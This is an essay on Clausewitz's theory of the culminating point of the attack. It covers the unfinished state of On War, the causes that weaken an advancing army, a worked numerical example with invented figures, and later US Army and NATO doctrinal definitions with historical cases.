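# The culminating point of the attack and the limits of expansion

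## Attack, defence and superiority of force

The culminating point of the attack is the point at which an attacking army has only just enough strength left to hold what it has taken. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the concept in *On War*, a treatise published after he died in 1831, to explain how an army can keep winning ground and end up worse off than if it had stopped. An attacking army usually grows weaker as it advances, while the ground it has to protect grows larger. If it goes on past the culminating point, the defender can strike back, and the attacker may lose far more than the last stretch of ground was worth.

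Much of that outline also holds for agents other than armies. Suppose a gardener with ten free hours a week is clearing an overgrown field, and each cleared bed needs an hour's weeding every week. The first beds go quickly, but by the tenth the weeding takes up all ten hours. The gardener can still clear an eleventh by skipping some of the weeding, and for a week or two this looks like progress. Then weeds spread from the neglected beds to their neighbours, and by autumn there may be fewer than ten clear beds. War is harsher than this example because it involves an opponent, and a defending general may wait to act until the attacker is most stretched.

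### The book and its unfinished state

Clausewitz joined the Prussian army in 1792, when he was about twelve. The French captured him in the campaign of 1806, and he entered Russian service in 1812. From 1818 he directed the General Academy of War in Berlin, where he had time to write. In 1830 the army moved him to the artillery, and he sealed his papers in labelled packets. He died of cholera the next year. His widow, Marie, opened the packets and published *On War* in three volumes between 1832 and 1834. American war colleges adopted it as a key text much later. Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* dates its adoption to 1976 at the Naval War College, 1978 at the Air War College and 1981 at the Army War College.

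Scholars dispute how much of *On War* Clausewitz had finished. In a note of July 1827, he called the first six of its eight books a formless mass that he meant to revise, and said he had sketched the chapters of the seventh, on the attack. In an undated note, he wrote that he considered only the first chapter of Book I complete and that he had thrown the subjects of Book VII together in haste. The historian Azar Gat argued that Clausewitz's wife, Marie, printed these notes in the wrong order. If he wrote the undated note first, he had time to nearly finish his revision. Raymond Aron thought Clausewitz had run out of time, and advised reading the whole book in the light of the one finished chapter.

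Donker (2016), in *The Genesis of Clausewitz's On War Reconsidered*, compared the printed text with the surviving manuscripts, two of which he had found in Koblenz. Clausewitz had rewritten the first three chapters of Book I at a late stage, and it is plausible that he was then content with only one of them, which favours Aron's view. However, Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, lists Jon Sumida's *Decoding Clausewitz* (2008) as treating *On War* as completed, and adds that others disagree.

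Book VII looks like a sketch. Chapter 4, on why an attack loses force, is a numbered list followed by a line of examples that Clausewitz never worked out. Chapter 5, on the culminating point of the attack, fills about a page, and in the manuscript it ends with a reference to a separate essay on the culminating point of victory. According to the editor's note in Clausewitz's *On War, vol. 3*, this essay was found in an envelope of dissertations kept as materials and appears to be a revision of the sketched chapter, so it stands at the end of Book VII. Some editions number it as chapter 22. It sets out in continuous prose what chapters 4 and 5 only outline, and it is the main source for the theory. It is more finished than those chapters, but Clausewitz kept it among his raw materials and never declared himself satisfied with it.

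We can be more certain that Clausewitz held the main claims than of the status of any one chapter. In the undated note, he listed some propositions about war that he thought evident without difficulty, including that defence is a stronger form of war than attack and that every attack loses strength as it progresses. He may not have started from these ideas. Donker identifies a set of 177 aphorisms, probably from about 1816 or 1817, as the first version of the book, and finds nothing in them that corresponds to Books V to VIII. Clausewitz therefore probably developed the theory of the attack later.

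### Superiority

A strategic attack is a campaign to take territory or overthrow an enemy, as distinct from an assault in one battle. Its object may be a whole country or a single fortress. According to Clausewitz, it succeeds through superiority ("preponderance" in older translations), the attacker's surplus of physical and moral strength over the defender's at the place that matters. "Moral" has its nineteenth-century sense here and covers the courage, confidence and general spirit of the troops, which can differ widely between armies of the same size.

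Because superiority is a difference between two quantities, it can rise while the attacker's own numbers fall. If 60,000 men attack 40,000, the attacker has a surplus of 20,000. If the attacker then loses 10,000 men and the defender 20,000, the attacking army is smaller, but its surplus has grown to 30,000. A victory normally has this effect, and Clausewitz remarks that otherwise nobody would sacrifice so much for one. The arithmetic leaves out moral strength, which no one can quantify, and the location of the troops. A regiment guarding a depot a hundred miles back still belongs to the army, but it adds nothing to the surplus at the front.

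### Why defence is the stronger form

Clausewitz begins Book VI by saying that the defender wants to keep what he has and the attacker wants to take it. With equal means on both sides, keeping is easier than taking, partly because every pause in the attack, whether from misjudgement, fear or laziness, helps the defender, who only needs things to stay as they are. The defender can also choose and prepare the place where he will fight. When the war is in the defender's own country, Clausewitz adds, he also has his fortresses and supplies nearby and the support of the population.

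Despite this strength, the defender gains less from success. His aim is "negative" in the sense that success leaves him with what he already had, whereas the attacker's "positive" aim, if he achieves it, adds to his means of carrying on the war. Clausewitz concludes that a commander should defend only as long as weakness compels him to, and should attack once he is strong enough. Defence in his sense includes striking back, and he regards a defence that never returns a blow as absurd.

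Clausewitz's claim that defence is stronger means that the same troops can resist more when they defend than they can overcome when they attack. It does not mean that defenders usually win, or that defending is usually the better policy. An attacker can still win if he has enough surplus force to make up the difference.

Clausewitz supports this by pointing to what commanders do. If attack were the stronger form and also offered the larger prize, no one would have a reason to defend, yet armies defend all the time. He adds that a general who fights in two theatres at once attacks with his stronger army and defends with his weaker one, and that the reverse is unheard of. The first argument is sound, but it shows only that defence must offer something that attack does not. The second is evidence of what generals believe, which is how Clausewitz himself presents it, and generals can be wrong.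 A commander may also attack with his stronger army simply because he sends most of his troops where he hopes to gain most.

The balance between attack and defence on the battlefield has shifted repeatedly. In Clausewitz's account, the attack gained the upper hand three times between the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) and his own day, as troops learned to manoeuvre better, to cross broken ground and to mass against a thin line. Each time, the defence changed its methods and recovered. F. N. Maude, who edited the English text, thought that modern artillery had shifted the balance again. In a footnote to *On War, vol. 3*, he estimated that the attack had gained in proportion to the square of the guns' range, and the defence only in proportion to the range itself. The trench fighting of 1914–18 hardly supported this estimate. These arguments concern tactics, whereas the case for defence over a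 whole campaign rests more on distance, supply and the attitude of the inhabitants, which longer-ranged guns do not by themselves change.

### The defence inside every attack

Clausewitz argues in Book VII, chapter 2, that attack and defence are never separate, so an attacker also faces the defender's problems. No army can advance without stopping to sleep and, every so often, to wait for food and reinforcements. While it is stopped, it is defending. It also needs the territory behind it to survive. The troops at the front cannot cover all of that territory, so others must stay back to guard it.

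When the attacker halts, he must defend himself in poor conditions. At nightfall the defender is in a position he chose and knows, and may have entrenched, while the attacker has groped his way into a camp in country he has never seen. The attacker's disadvantage grows over a longer halt, because the defender is close to his fortresses and stores and the attacker, in Clausewitz's comparison, is like a bird on a tree.

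A counterattack is a proper part of a defence and strengthens it, but an attack gains nothing when the attacker stops to defend. At best he loses time, and at worst the defender chooses that moment to strike. Clausewitz calls this defensive element a "retarding weight" and the attack's "seed of mortality". The last halt matters most, because an attack that does not lead directly to peace must end in a defence, wherever the army happens to be. Clausewitz wanted commanders to take that final defence into account when planning the attack.

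The idea that an attack can go too far seems to conflict with the claim that defence is the stronger form of war. An attacker who is strong enough to attack ought to be more than strong enough to defend once he halts, so he could never go too far. Clausewitz raises this difficulty himself at the end of chapter 5. A partial answer is that some defensive situations are much stronger than others, and a halted invader has few of the advantages that make defence strong.

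### Lines of communication and freedom of action

An army depends on the country behind it for supplies, reinforcements and orders, which reach it along its line of communication. It would also retreat along this route. In Clausewitz's day an army in enemy country could take much of its food on the spot, but men, weapons and most ammunition still had to come from home. Clausewitz counts a road as a line of communication only if the army has set up magazines, hospitals and post stations along it, with officers in charge and garrisons to protect them.

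An invader depends on a single road more than a defender at home does. The defender can switch roads because his government's officials are everywhere and the people are friendly. The invader can usually use only the road by which he came, because the inhabitants along it have seen his army and put up with his officials. Clausewitz expects that people along any other road would drive those officials out unless a strong garrison arrived first. The invader's dependence on his road grows with the size of his army, which Clausewitz compares to a tree that is easy to transplant while it is small.

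The invader loses freedom of action, meaning the range of courses an agent can still take, such as advancing, halting or withdrawing in good order. Clausewitz does not formally define the term, but he writes of an army's freedom in its movements and of how an invading army becomes more restricted. Freedom of action differs from superiority. An army deep in enemy country may still be the stronger side and win every battle it is offered, yet depend on a single road for supplies and have only one direction in which it can safely retreat.

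Clausewitz warned against overrating threats to an army's line of communication. He dismissed theorists who calculated an army's prospects from the width of its base and the angles of its supply lines. A raid that captures one convoy does some damage but will not force a retreat. Good troops under a resolute leader can often cut their way out when the enemy closes the road behind them. Supply difficulties take a long time to have a decisive effect, and a decisive victory may remove them first. A successful invader's line grows longer as he advances, and Clausewitz thought the danger to it serious mainly when it was very long and badly placed, above all when it ran through a population in revolt.

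### Superiority as a means

Even if an advance reduces the attacker's superiority in most cases, Clausewitz rejects the cautious course of halting early, while most of that superiority remains. He argues in the essay on the culminating point of victory that superiority is a means, and that a commander who halts merely to preserve it has mistaken it for the end.

The attacker's aim is a peace on good terms. In his note of 1827, Clausewitz distinguished two kinds of war by their aims. In one, the attacker wants to overthrow the enemy so that he can dictate the terms. In the other, he wants some territory on the frontier, to keep or to trade away in negotiations. Either way, the gain is provisional until there is a settlement. Chapter 5 describes the attacker as buying advantages that will be useful in the peace negotiations and paying for them at once in troops.

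A commander can therefore err by stopping too soon or by advancing too far. Clausewitz says it would be an error not to use the last remnant of superiority if it would be enough to bring the enemy down. If it would not be enough, using it gains nothing and leaves the commander exposed. So a shrinking superiority is not in itself a reason to stop. The commander has to judge whether what remains will last until the enemy makes peace, which depends on how quickly the advance uses it up.

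## Why an advancing force grows weaker

A retreating enemy also faces difficulties, so Clausewitz weighs the gains of an advance against its losses in his essay on the culminating point of victory. He lists seven ways an advancing army grows stronger relative to its opponent and five ways it grows weaker.

### What the attacker gains

The attacker's most immediate gain is the damage he does to the enemy's army, which may keep losing men after the battle. Clausewitz expected a good army to lose most at the moment of defeat and then steady itself, and a poor one to lose more every day. The attacker has to judge which kind he has beaten, because a halt that makes sense against a good army would give a poor one time to recover just as it was collapsing.

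The retreating army also loses the magazines, depots and bridges it leaves behind, while the attacker has no comparable loss. Clausewitz thought this difference had become minor by his own time.

An attacker who conquers territory can feed his army from it and keep the defender from raising men there. Clausewitz thought the loss of provinces hardly mattered until the attacker had a quarter or a third of the country behind him. Even then it affects the fighting slowly and indirectly, since a province's recruits may already be in the army and the defender doesn't miss new ones until the next levy. Clausewitz warned commanders not to endanger themselves for either benefit.

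A deep advance may also disrupt the enemy's government. If the shape of the country allows the attacker to cut some provinces off from the rest, those provinces soon stop contributing to the war. Finally, the enemy's allies may desert him or even join the conqueror, and his own troops and people may lose heart.

### What the advance costs

Fortresses take troops away from an advancing army. If the attacker marches past one, its garrison can come out and raid the road behind him, so he has to leave men to watch it. Clausewitz put the number at no less than twice the garrison for any fortress near the line of communication, and said besieging a single large one takes a small army. The exchange favours the defender, because often half the garrison had taken no part in the war before. Clausewitz thought this drain alone could soon outweigh everything the attacker had gained. If the defender was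 besieging fortresses himself before his defeat, he also gets back the troops he used for those sieges when he retreats.

Once an attacker crosses the frontier, he controls only the ground his troops occupy, so he leaves garrisons in the large towns and posts along the roads. Clausewitz considered these detachments a smaller problem than the army's strategic flanks, the country on either side of its line of communication. At home the army faces no threat there, but in enemy country a raid can come from any direction, and even a small one has some chance of success against a long, thinly guarded road. Clausewitz thought this danger grew faster than the distance, because a long, insecure line also encourages the enemy to attack it.

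The army also moves away from its source of replacements, while the defender falls back towards his. Clausewitz compared a conquering army to a lamp whose flame shrinks as the oil sinks further below it. Rich conquered provinces can make up part of the shortage, but they provide resources less promptly than the attacker's own country, and they cannot supply men. Mistakes take longer to discover and correct. If the ruler has stayed at home, the commander must also wait for decisions he lacks the authority to make.

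The last two causes of weakening that Clausewitz lists are outside the attacker's control. Other states may help the defender, and the defender may fight harder as his danger increases. Meanwhile, the winning side often relaxes because its danger has passed, although it needs renewed effort to follow up its success.

The sketch in Book VII, chapter 4, lists seven causes of decline and no numbered gains. Most of the causes reappear in the essay: occupying the country, guarding the rear, distance from depots, sieges and slackening effort. The sketch adds losses from battle and sickness, and the departure of the attacker's allies. It leaves out the defender's greater efforts and the states that come to his rescue. The lists probably differ because chapter 4 deals with the strength of the attacker's own forces, which Clausewitz calls his absolute power, whereas the essay compares the two sides.

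Flanigan, a US Army major, makes a similar distinction in *The Culminating Point and U.S. Army Tactical Doctrine* (1991). An army can exhaust its fuel, ammunition or soldiers without contact with the enemy. This leaves it open to defeat, but it may come to no harm if no stronger enemy attacks before fresh supplies arrive. In 1944 the Allied commander, Eisenhower, gave Montgomery's forces priority for fuel over Patton's. Patton kept attacking, and some of his leading units ran out of fuel in front of the enemy. Flanigan also cites Desert One, the failed American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, where machinery broke down without any Iranian action. That case fits Clausewitz's theory less well, because the rescuers were on a single raid and had no conquests to guard.

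### Distance, area, flanks and time

Grouping these losses of strength by what makes them grow, which Clausewitz did not do, shows which ones a commander can limit and which might turn into gains.

| What grows | Costs to the attacker | What can reduce or reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from home | Slower supplies, replacements and orders | Rich provinces supply food and money, but no men |
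| Area occupied | Garrisons and sieges | Captured towns yield supplies, and captured fortresses protect the road |
| Length of exposed flank | Guards and escorts | Fortresses, better roads and good treatment of the inhabitants |
| Time | Sickness, straggling and slackening effort | Rest and reinforcements, which the enemy also gets |
| Reactions of others | Harder resistance, new enemies and departing allies | The enemy may lose heart, and his allies may leave him |

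How much distance weakens an advancing army depends on the country it crosses as well as on the number of miles. Clausewitz contrasted the road from Cologne to Paris, where a merchant's contract could procure millions of rations, with the road from Vilna to Moscow, where an army had to seize every cart. Fodder runs short first, because a horse's ration weighs about ten times as much as a man's and is the hardest supply to bring from far away. Too much cavalry and artillery may therefore weaken an army. Later writers call the decline of power with distance the loss-of-strength gradient.

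The shape of the conquest determines how fast the garrisons multiply. Suppose an attacker occupies a strip 50 km wide. He holds 5,000 square kilometres after 100 km and 10,000 after 200 km, so the area grows in proportion to the distance. If he occupies a triangle that is always as wide at the frontier as it is deep, he also holds 5,000 square kilometres after 100 km, but 20,000 after 200 km. A narrow strip needs fewer garrisons but has enemy country close to the road along its whole length. In Book VIII, on the planning of wars, Clausewitz accepts this risk for an attacker who hopes to overthrow his enemy quickly, because he thinks widening the conquest to make it safe would take too much force away from the main attack.

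An army weakens over time even if it gains no ground. Marching weakens it further, and in Book V Clausewitz compares the destructive effect of marching to that of combat. A soldier who falls ill in quarters can rest indoors, but one who falls ill on the march may go hours without help and become a straggler. Those who recover struggle to catch up with an army that is still advancing. Clausewitz expected an army to arrive much weaker after a march of 100 German miles (roughly 750 km), even if no enemy had been near it.

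Clausewitz's clearest evidence that movement alone can weaken an army comes from General Yorck's Prussian corps, which marched back and forth without making a single long advance. The corps started the campaign of August 1813 with about 40,000 men and had 12,000 left at the battle of Leipzig in October. It lost about 12,000 men in its main battles and the other 16,000, two-fifths of its original strength, to other causes, all within eight weeks. These figures come from one hard campaign and do not give a normal rate of loss, but they suggest that neither the distance from the frontier nor the number of battles fully measures the wear on an army. Clausewitz made the same point about the French advance on Moscow in 1812, where most of the missing men had not fallen in battle.

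An attacker cannot reduce all the causes of his weakening at once. If he halts, his supply lines, occupied territory and exposed flanks stop growing, but sickness continues and the enemy has longer to recruit. If he hurries, he gives the enemy less time but wears out his own men and horses faster.

### Reactions that help or harm

Other people's reactions can strengthen or weaken the attacker. Clausewitz noted that most of the gains and losses in his account can occur together and partly offset each other. Discouragement and greater effort are exceptions because they are opposite responses to the same defeat. Some nations drop their weapons in terror after a first defeat, while others resist more strongly than before. He judged which response was likely by the character of the people and the government, the nature of the country, and its alliances.

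When civilians take up arms, it is harder to predict how much an occupation will weaken the attacker. Clausewitz advised them to avoid the enemy's main army and attack his flanks and rear. The attacker then has to guard his convoys, bridges and posts. He dislikes scattering his army, so at first he sends small detachments. The inhabitants overwhelm some of these, and their success brings more civilians into the fight. Clausewitz compared the process to evaporation, which depends on how much surface is exposed. An army that spreads out to control more country gives the resistance more to attack. Clausewitz did not think armed civilians could normally expel an invader alone, and wanted them to work with a regular army.

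Alliances can also shift for or against the attacker. When an attacker conquers a large state with small allies, those allies usually leave it quickly, and the attacker grows stronger with each blow. A small state in danger of destruction is more likely to find protectors. Even governments that helped put it in danger may change sides to prevent its complete downfall. In both cases, Clausewitz expected the effect to increase as the attacker advanced.

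In Book VI, Clausewitz argues that the interests of European states are so entangled that most of them have more to gain from preserving the existing order than from changing it. A defender can therefore usually count on more foreign help than an attacker. Critics pointed to Poland, a country of eight million people that three neighbours divided among themselves while the rest of Europe stood by. Clausewitz replied that Poland had long ceased to act as an independent state, and that no one could protect for ever a country that could not defend itself. This narrows his claim considerably, because it implies that protectors help states that can already put up a fight, and a small state that collapses at once may find none. The reply also explains away the most obvious counterexample rather easily, since almost any abandoned state will look, in hindsight, past saving.

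### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects combine. An attacker starts with 200,000 men and a defender with 120,000, and they fight no battles. Over each 100 km, the attacker loses 5% of his remaining force to sickness and then leaves 8,000 men behind as guards, while the defender gains 5,000 recruits.

| Distance | Attacker at the front | Defender | Attacker's surplus |
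|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 km | 182,000 | 125,000 | 57,000 |
| 200 km | 164,900 | 130,000 | 34,900 |
| 300 km | 148,655 | 135,000 | 13,655 |
| 400 km | about 133,200 | 140,000 | about −6,800 |

The attacker still has more men than the defender after 300 km but has fewer after 400 km. If the numbers change evenly in between, the two forces are equal after about 367 km. Flanigan graphs the same pattern, with the attacker's strength falling over time until it equals the defender's. These figures leave out moral strength and the advantages of ground.

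The change has several causes. By 400 km the attacker has lost about 34,800 men to sickness and posted 32,000 as guards, and the defender has gained 20,000. The attacker could call back some of the guards, but only by giving up the protection of the road. The whole invading army still has about 165,200 men, well above the defender's 140,000, so someone who counted all of them might not realise that the attacker was outnumbered at the front.

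Changing only the number of recruits affects the distance at which the forces become equal. If the defender's people lose heart and he gains none, that distance is about 490 km. If they rally and he gains 10,000 over each 100 km, it is about 295 km. The attacker's army declines in the same way in all three cases, so the difference of nearly 200 km comes from how the defender's people respond.

The calculation treats each factor as constant, which Clausewitz would not have accepted. In his account, longer flanks encourage more raids, and the defender's recruitment may change suddenly after a defeat. If each stage required more guards than the last, the crossing would come sooner.

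### When the defender weakens faster

Clausewitz concedes in chapter 4 that the defender may lose as much as the attacker or even more, in which case the attacker's superiority grows as he advances, but he says this rarely happens. In chapter 5 he says more mildly that superiority may increase but diminishes in most cases.

He bases part of his argument on which troops are counted. A comparison, he says, cannot always include all the troops in the field and may have to take only those at the front or at other decisive points. This makes the attacker's position look worse, because every guard he posts leaves the front at once, while the provinces he conquers weaken the defender only later. In the worked example, the attacker has 18,000 fewer men at the front after the first 100 km. His surplus would stay at 80,000 only if the defender also lost 18,000 men, or 15% of the defending army, over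 that distance and kept losing heavily at every stage.

A victory can produce losses on that scale, but only for a time. Suppose the two armies fight after 200 km, and the attacker loses 10,000 men and the defender 30,000. The attacker's surplus rises from 34,900 to 54,900. If everything else continues as before, the forces become equal after about 474 km, only about 107 km further than without the battle.

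Clausewitz's own account of retreats suggests that defenders may weaken faster than their attackers more often than he says. In Book VI he distinguishes an army that withdraws deliberately from one that has lost a battle. The first can stop each day to fight from good ground, inflicting at least as many losses as it suffers. It can also eat the food along its route before the pursuer arrives, and it often meets reinforcements. But an army that retreats a long way after a defeat loses men out of all proportion, and may break up completely if the enemy pursues hard. Clausewitz adds that energetic pursuit had been almost universal in modern wars. If so, many defenders must weaken faster than their attackers for at least part of the campaign, and his claim that the attacker usually weakens faster is more plausible for a long advance against an army that has recovered or was never beaten.

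The historical evidence in Book VII is thin. In the essay, Clausewitz gives no particular examples of the attacker's decline because he thinks there are so many. He says that before Napoleon every campaign ended with the victorious army looking for a position it could hold, and that only since then had some attackers advanced without interruption until the enemy fell. But an army can stop for reasons other than exhaustion. In Book VI he blames the failure of most attacks on half-hearted governments and says that many attackers halted because they were afraid to fight. Their campaigns are weak evidence of how fast an advance wears out an army.

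Clausewitz ends Chapter 4 with a short list of wars, which also does not settle whether an advancing force grows weaker. He lists the French campaigns in Austria and Prussia, which succeeded, the French campaigns in Russia and Spain, which failed, and the allied campaign in France, which took Paris in 1814. Even the successful attackers may have grown weaker relative to their enemies as they advanced, since a shrinking surplus of strength can still be enough to win. Clausewitz does not give the figures needed to check this.

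A historian who studied only long campaigns would find the attacker weakening more often than he does in attacks generally. A defender who weakens very quickly tends to make peace before the attacker has gone far, so the advances that last long enough to show a gradual decline are mostly those in which the defender held out.

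## What the culminating point is

In Book VII, chapter 5, Clausewitz defines the culminating point as the point at which an attacker's remaining troops are "just sufficient to maintain a defensive" until peace comes. He writes that a few attacks lead straight to peace, but most only reach this point. If the attacker continues past it, the enemy's counterattack is usually stronger than the original attack.

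The army has to hold out until there is peace, so where the culminating point falls depends partly on how long the war will last. An attacker who could defend his conquests for three months has stopped in time if the enemy makes peace after two, but has gone too far if the enemy fights on for a year.

An army at its culminating point may look very successful. It still holds everything it has taken and may have won every battle.

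Clausewitz is slightly inconsistent about where the point lies. In the same chapter he says that an attacker who wants territory must keep advancing until his superiority is exhausted. At that moment he would have just enough force to defend only if a defence always needed as many men as the enemy had, and Clausewitz thinks a good defence needs fewer. The strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted in Flynn's *Climax or Conclusion* (1993), later put the point where the attacker is about to lose effective superiority. Flynn, a US Army major, also gives a version of Clausewitz's definition that includes a clause about "a significant loss of combat power by one side or the other". J. J. Graham's translation of the chapter has no such clause, and "combat power" is a term from modern American doctrine.

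### Equal numbers, a stalled advance and a failing defence

As an attacker's surplus shrinks, his numbers may fall to the defender's level, he may become too weak to push the defender back, or he may become too weak to hold what he has. Clausewitz's culminating point is the last moment when the attacker can still hold what he has. These three changes can happen far apart, and their order can vary between campaigns.

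In the invented campaign of the previous section, the two armies were equal in number after about 367 km. Suppose the attacker needs 1.2 men for every defender to drive the enemy out of a position. He has that many until about 240 km. Suppose also that, once he halts on good ground, he can hold it with 0.9 men for every enemy soldier. He could then defend his conquests as far as about 438 km. The armies become equal between these distances, but that doesn't change whether he can attack or defend successfully.

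With these figures, an attacker could never go too far against a defender who fought for every position, because the attacker would have to stop about 200 km short of any danger. Clausewitz noticed this apparent contradiction at the end of chapter 5.

But an invader who halts in a bad position with a long road to guard may need more men than his enemy. If he needs 1.15 men for every enemy soldier, his culminating point moves back to about 270 km, well before the numbers are equal. If the defender chooses to retreat, the attacker doesn't need the strength to push him back. He can march unopposed past 240 km and then 270 km, and he will still have the larger army for almost another 100 km.

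### Pauses, exhaustion and defeat

An attacker may stop for a while without having reached his culminating point. Clausewitz says in Book VII, chapter 3, that an attack often regains strength after a rest, and that this does not make it two separate attacks. An attacker may also stop sooner than he expected and still intend to go on. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), known as AJP-5, calls such a stop an "operational pause", a temporary halt to certain activities that lets a force recover and avoid culmination. The enemy can also use the time to rest and bring up supplies, so the attacker may end the pause no stronger relative to the enemy, or even weaker.

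It can be hard to tell a pause from culmination. In its 1993 manual, the US Army cited Patton's 1944 advance across France, which stalled for lack of supplies, as an example of culmination. Flynn disagrees. In his account, Patton was only meant to protect the flank of the larger forces, but he persuaded his superior, Bradley, to let him push on towards Metz, hoping that Eisenhower would have to accept the result. Flynn argues that Eisenhower stopped Patton before he reached his culminating point, and that going on to the Rhine with open flanks would have taken him past it.

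Both views are partly right, because they concern forces of different sizes. A tank unit that has run out of fuel cannot continue its attack, but the Allied armies as a whole could hold what they had taken and prepare a new offensive, so they had not reached the culminating point in Clausewitz's sense.

Passing the culminating point is different from being exhausted or defeated. Flanigan pointed out that an exhausted army may come to no harm if no stronger enemy attacks it. A fresh army may be past its culminating point if it has taken more country than it can defend against a large enemy. An army can lose a battle in the first week of a campaign, long before its advance has worn it down, and an army past its culminating point may escape defeat if the enemy doesn't notice its weakness.

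The "culminating point of victory" is Clausewitz's wider term for the point beyond which following up a success weakens the victor's position. It can apply to a defender who has beaten an invader and is deciding how far to chase him. It also covers political consequences, so a victor with plenty of troops to guard one more province may still be unwise to take it if that would bring a neutral neighbour into the war. Clausewitz does not strictly separate this term from the "culminating point of the attack", and he uses his essay on victory to explain both.

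### What the attacker can still do

An attacker's choices become worse as he approaches the culminating point, although the territory he holds continues to grow.

| Choice | Before the point | At the point | Beyond the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | He can take more ground and hold it | He may be able to take more ground, but could not hold it all | He may still gain ground if the enemy retreats, but this weakens him further |
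| Halt | He can defend himself and attack again later | He can just hold out until peace | He cannot hold everything unless help arrives |
| Bargain | He can offer to stop and threaten to go on | He can offer to give territory back, but has little left to threaten with | The enemy may prefer to take the territory back by force |
| Withdraw | He can leave in good order by a fairly short road | He can leave in good order, but gives up what he paid for | He may have to fight his way back along a long road |

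An attacker whose enemy overestimates him can still bargain with a threat he no longer has the strength to carry out. He therefore has a reason to appear able to continue, and perhaps to open negotiations before the enemy finds out that he cannot.

An attacker can recover some of the strength he lost in advancing by withdrawing. In the invented campaign, he had about 133,200 men at the front after 400 km, against 140,000 defenders. If he fell back 100 km, he could collect the 8,000 men guarding that stretch of road and would have about 141,200. But this works only if the enemy lets him go and his men stay healthy on the march. It also means giving up ground he has just fought for, which a commander or his government may find hard to accept.

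NATO planners aim to protect freedom of action from the start. It is one of the twelve principles of joint and multinational operations in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), known as AJP-3. In AJP-5, NATO tells commanders to preserve this freedom by preparing "branches", options for dealing with an opportunity or a setback in the current phase, and "sequels", options for what to do next. An attacker near his culminating point may have planned several sequels but have enough troops only for a defence or a withdrawal.

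### How military doctrine changed the definition

The US Army brought the culminating point into its main manual, Field Manual 100-5, in 1986. The passages Flynn quotes contain two slightly different tests. In the chapter on offensive operations, an attacker culminates when he has spent so much strength that he "ceases to hold a significant advantage over the enemy". In an appendix, he culminates when his strength no longer exceeds the defender's. An attacker who needs a clear advantage to keep moving would meet the first test well before the second. Both differ slightly from Clausewitz's test, which depends on whether the attacker could defend himself after halting.

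NATO now defines the culmination point as the time and place where a force "no longer has the capability to continue an operation under current conditions". An attacking force reaches this point when it can no longer sustain its offensive and "must shift to the defence or risk counter-attack and defeat". AJP-3 has no entry for the term in its lexicon and refers readers to AJP-5 for the details of planning.

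NATO's general definition is easier to use than Clausewitz's. Staff officers can estimate when a force will run out of fuel or ammunition, for a convoy or an air campaign as well as an invasion. The words "under current conditions" also allow for recovery. A division that culminates on Monday may be able to attack again on Friday if supplies reach it.

However, a force that can continue may still be in the danger Clausewitz had in mind. An army might have a retreating enemy in front of it and fuel for another 100 km, but if it went that far, it would arrive with too few men to defend the longer road. It has not yet culminated by NATO's general definition, because it can continue its operation, but by Clausewitz's definition it ought to stop now. NATO's definition for attackers is closer to his because it includes the need to defend and the risk of a counterattack, but an attacker still culminates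 under it only when he can no longer sustain the offensive.

The goal of the attack has changed as well. NATO planners try to ensure that their own forces reach their objectives before culminating, and that the enemy culminates well before reaching its own. Clausewitz's attacker must also keep the objective until peace, so an army that captured a city with its last reserves would not have done enough. NATO does consider what happens afterwards, but not as part of its definition of culmination. AJP-3 tells commanders to plan early for transition and termination, and warns that gains can be reversed during a handover if nothing is in place to sustain them.

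### Culmination of a defender

The US Army extended the idea to defenders in the 1993 edition of Field Manual 100-5. A defender culminates when he "no longer has the capability to go on the counteroffensive or defend successfully". NATO uses almost the same words in AJP-5 and adds that such a force must be reinforced, disengage, or withdraw to avoid defeat. Flynn complains that the Army did not explain the new use. All six of the 1993 manual's examples were offensive operations carried over from the 1986 edition.

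Clausewitz had already written of a defender's culmination, but in a different sense from the 1993 manual's. In a passage from Book VI that Flynn quotes, he says that waiting helps the defender as long as the defender grows stronger and the attacker grows weaker. The defender also suffers losses while he waits, and eventually he gains nothing more from delay. He has then reached his point of culmination and must decide to act. He may be as strong as he will ever be, and it is time for him to attack, whereas a defender who has culminated in the manual's sense can no longer attack or hold his ground. A commander who confused the two meanings could wait for signs of collapse when he should already have struck.

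Flynn tested the 1993 definition on three defending forces, looking at how each used terrain, surprise, initiative and leadership.

At Gettysburg in July 1863, Colonel Joshua Chamberlain's Twentieth Maine Regiment, with fewer than 400 men, held the far left of the Union line on a hill called Little Round Top. Confederate attacks cost the regiment more than a third of its strength and almost all its ammunition. Chamberlain then ordered a bayonet charge that surprised the attackers, and his men took more than 400 prisoners.

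Near the Belgian town of Ypres in October 1914, the Germans outnumbered the Allied defenders by almost seven to one at times and had opened a large gap in the British line. Brigadier General Bulfin counterattacked with two battalions at dawn on 23 October. The Germans lost 490 killed and 791 captured, while the British lost 47 killed and 184 wounded. The Germans sent out only a few patrols for the rest of that day and night.

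In April 1951, on the Imjin River in Korea, about 800 men of the Gloucestershire Regiment held a position on the road to Seoul for three days against a corps-sized Chinese force, making small counterattacks throughout. They lost over two-thirds of their men and surrendered, but they had given other units time to retreat.

Flynn concludes that a defender culminates when he stops waiting and counterattacks, and that a good commander senses the moment by intuition. This is close to Clausewitz's meaning in Book VI. Flynn's view fits Little Round Top well, because Chamberlain could no longer hold his position by fire but could still charge. It fits the Imjin poorly, because the Gloucesters began counterattacking early in the battle and eventually surrendered. The 1993 definition fits the Gloucesters at the end of the battle, but not Chamberlain or Bulfin, who could still counterattack and did.

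The three cases are weak evidence for Flynn's confidence in intuition. He chose defenders who fought unusually well, and two of the three counterattacked successfully at the critical moment. A fair test would also include commanders who sensed the moment had come, charged and lost their regiments. The battles were also small and lasted hours or days, so they cannot show how a whole country's defence culminates over a campaign. They do show that a defender close to collapse may still be dangerous, which an attacker should consider before making a final push.

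### An early halt and a stalemate

An attacker who takes the province he wanted and halts with strength to spare has not culminated under any of these definitions. He still has a clear advantage, could continue, and has more than enough men to hold the province. Clausewitz allows for this in chapter 3, where he says that once an attack attains its object, it ceases and a defence begins.

This attacker may still reach his culminating point even if he stops advancing. In the invented campaign he had 164,900 men at the front after 200 km, against 130,000 defenders. Suppose he halts there without reinforcements, and each month he loses 5% of his men to sickness while the enemy gains 5,000 recruits. After two months he has about 148,800 men against 140,000, and after three about 141,400 against 145,000. Stopping early gave him only limited time to negotiate.

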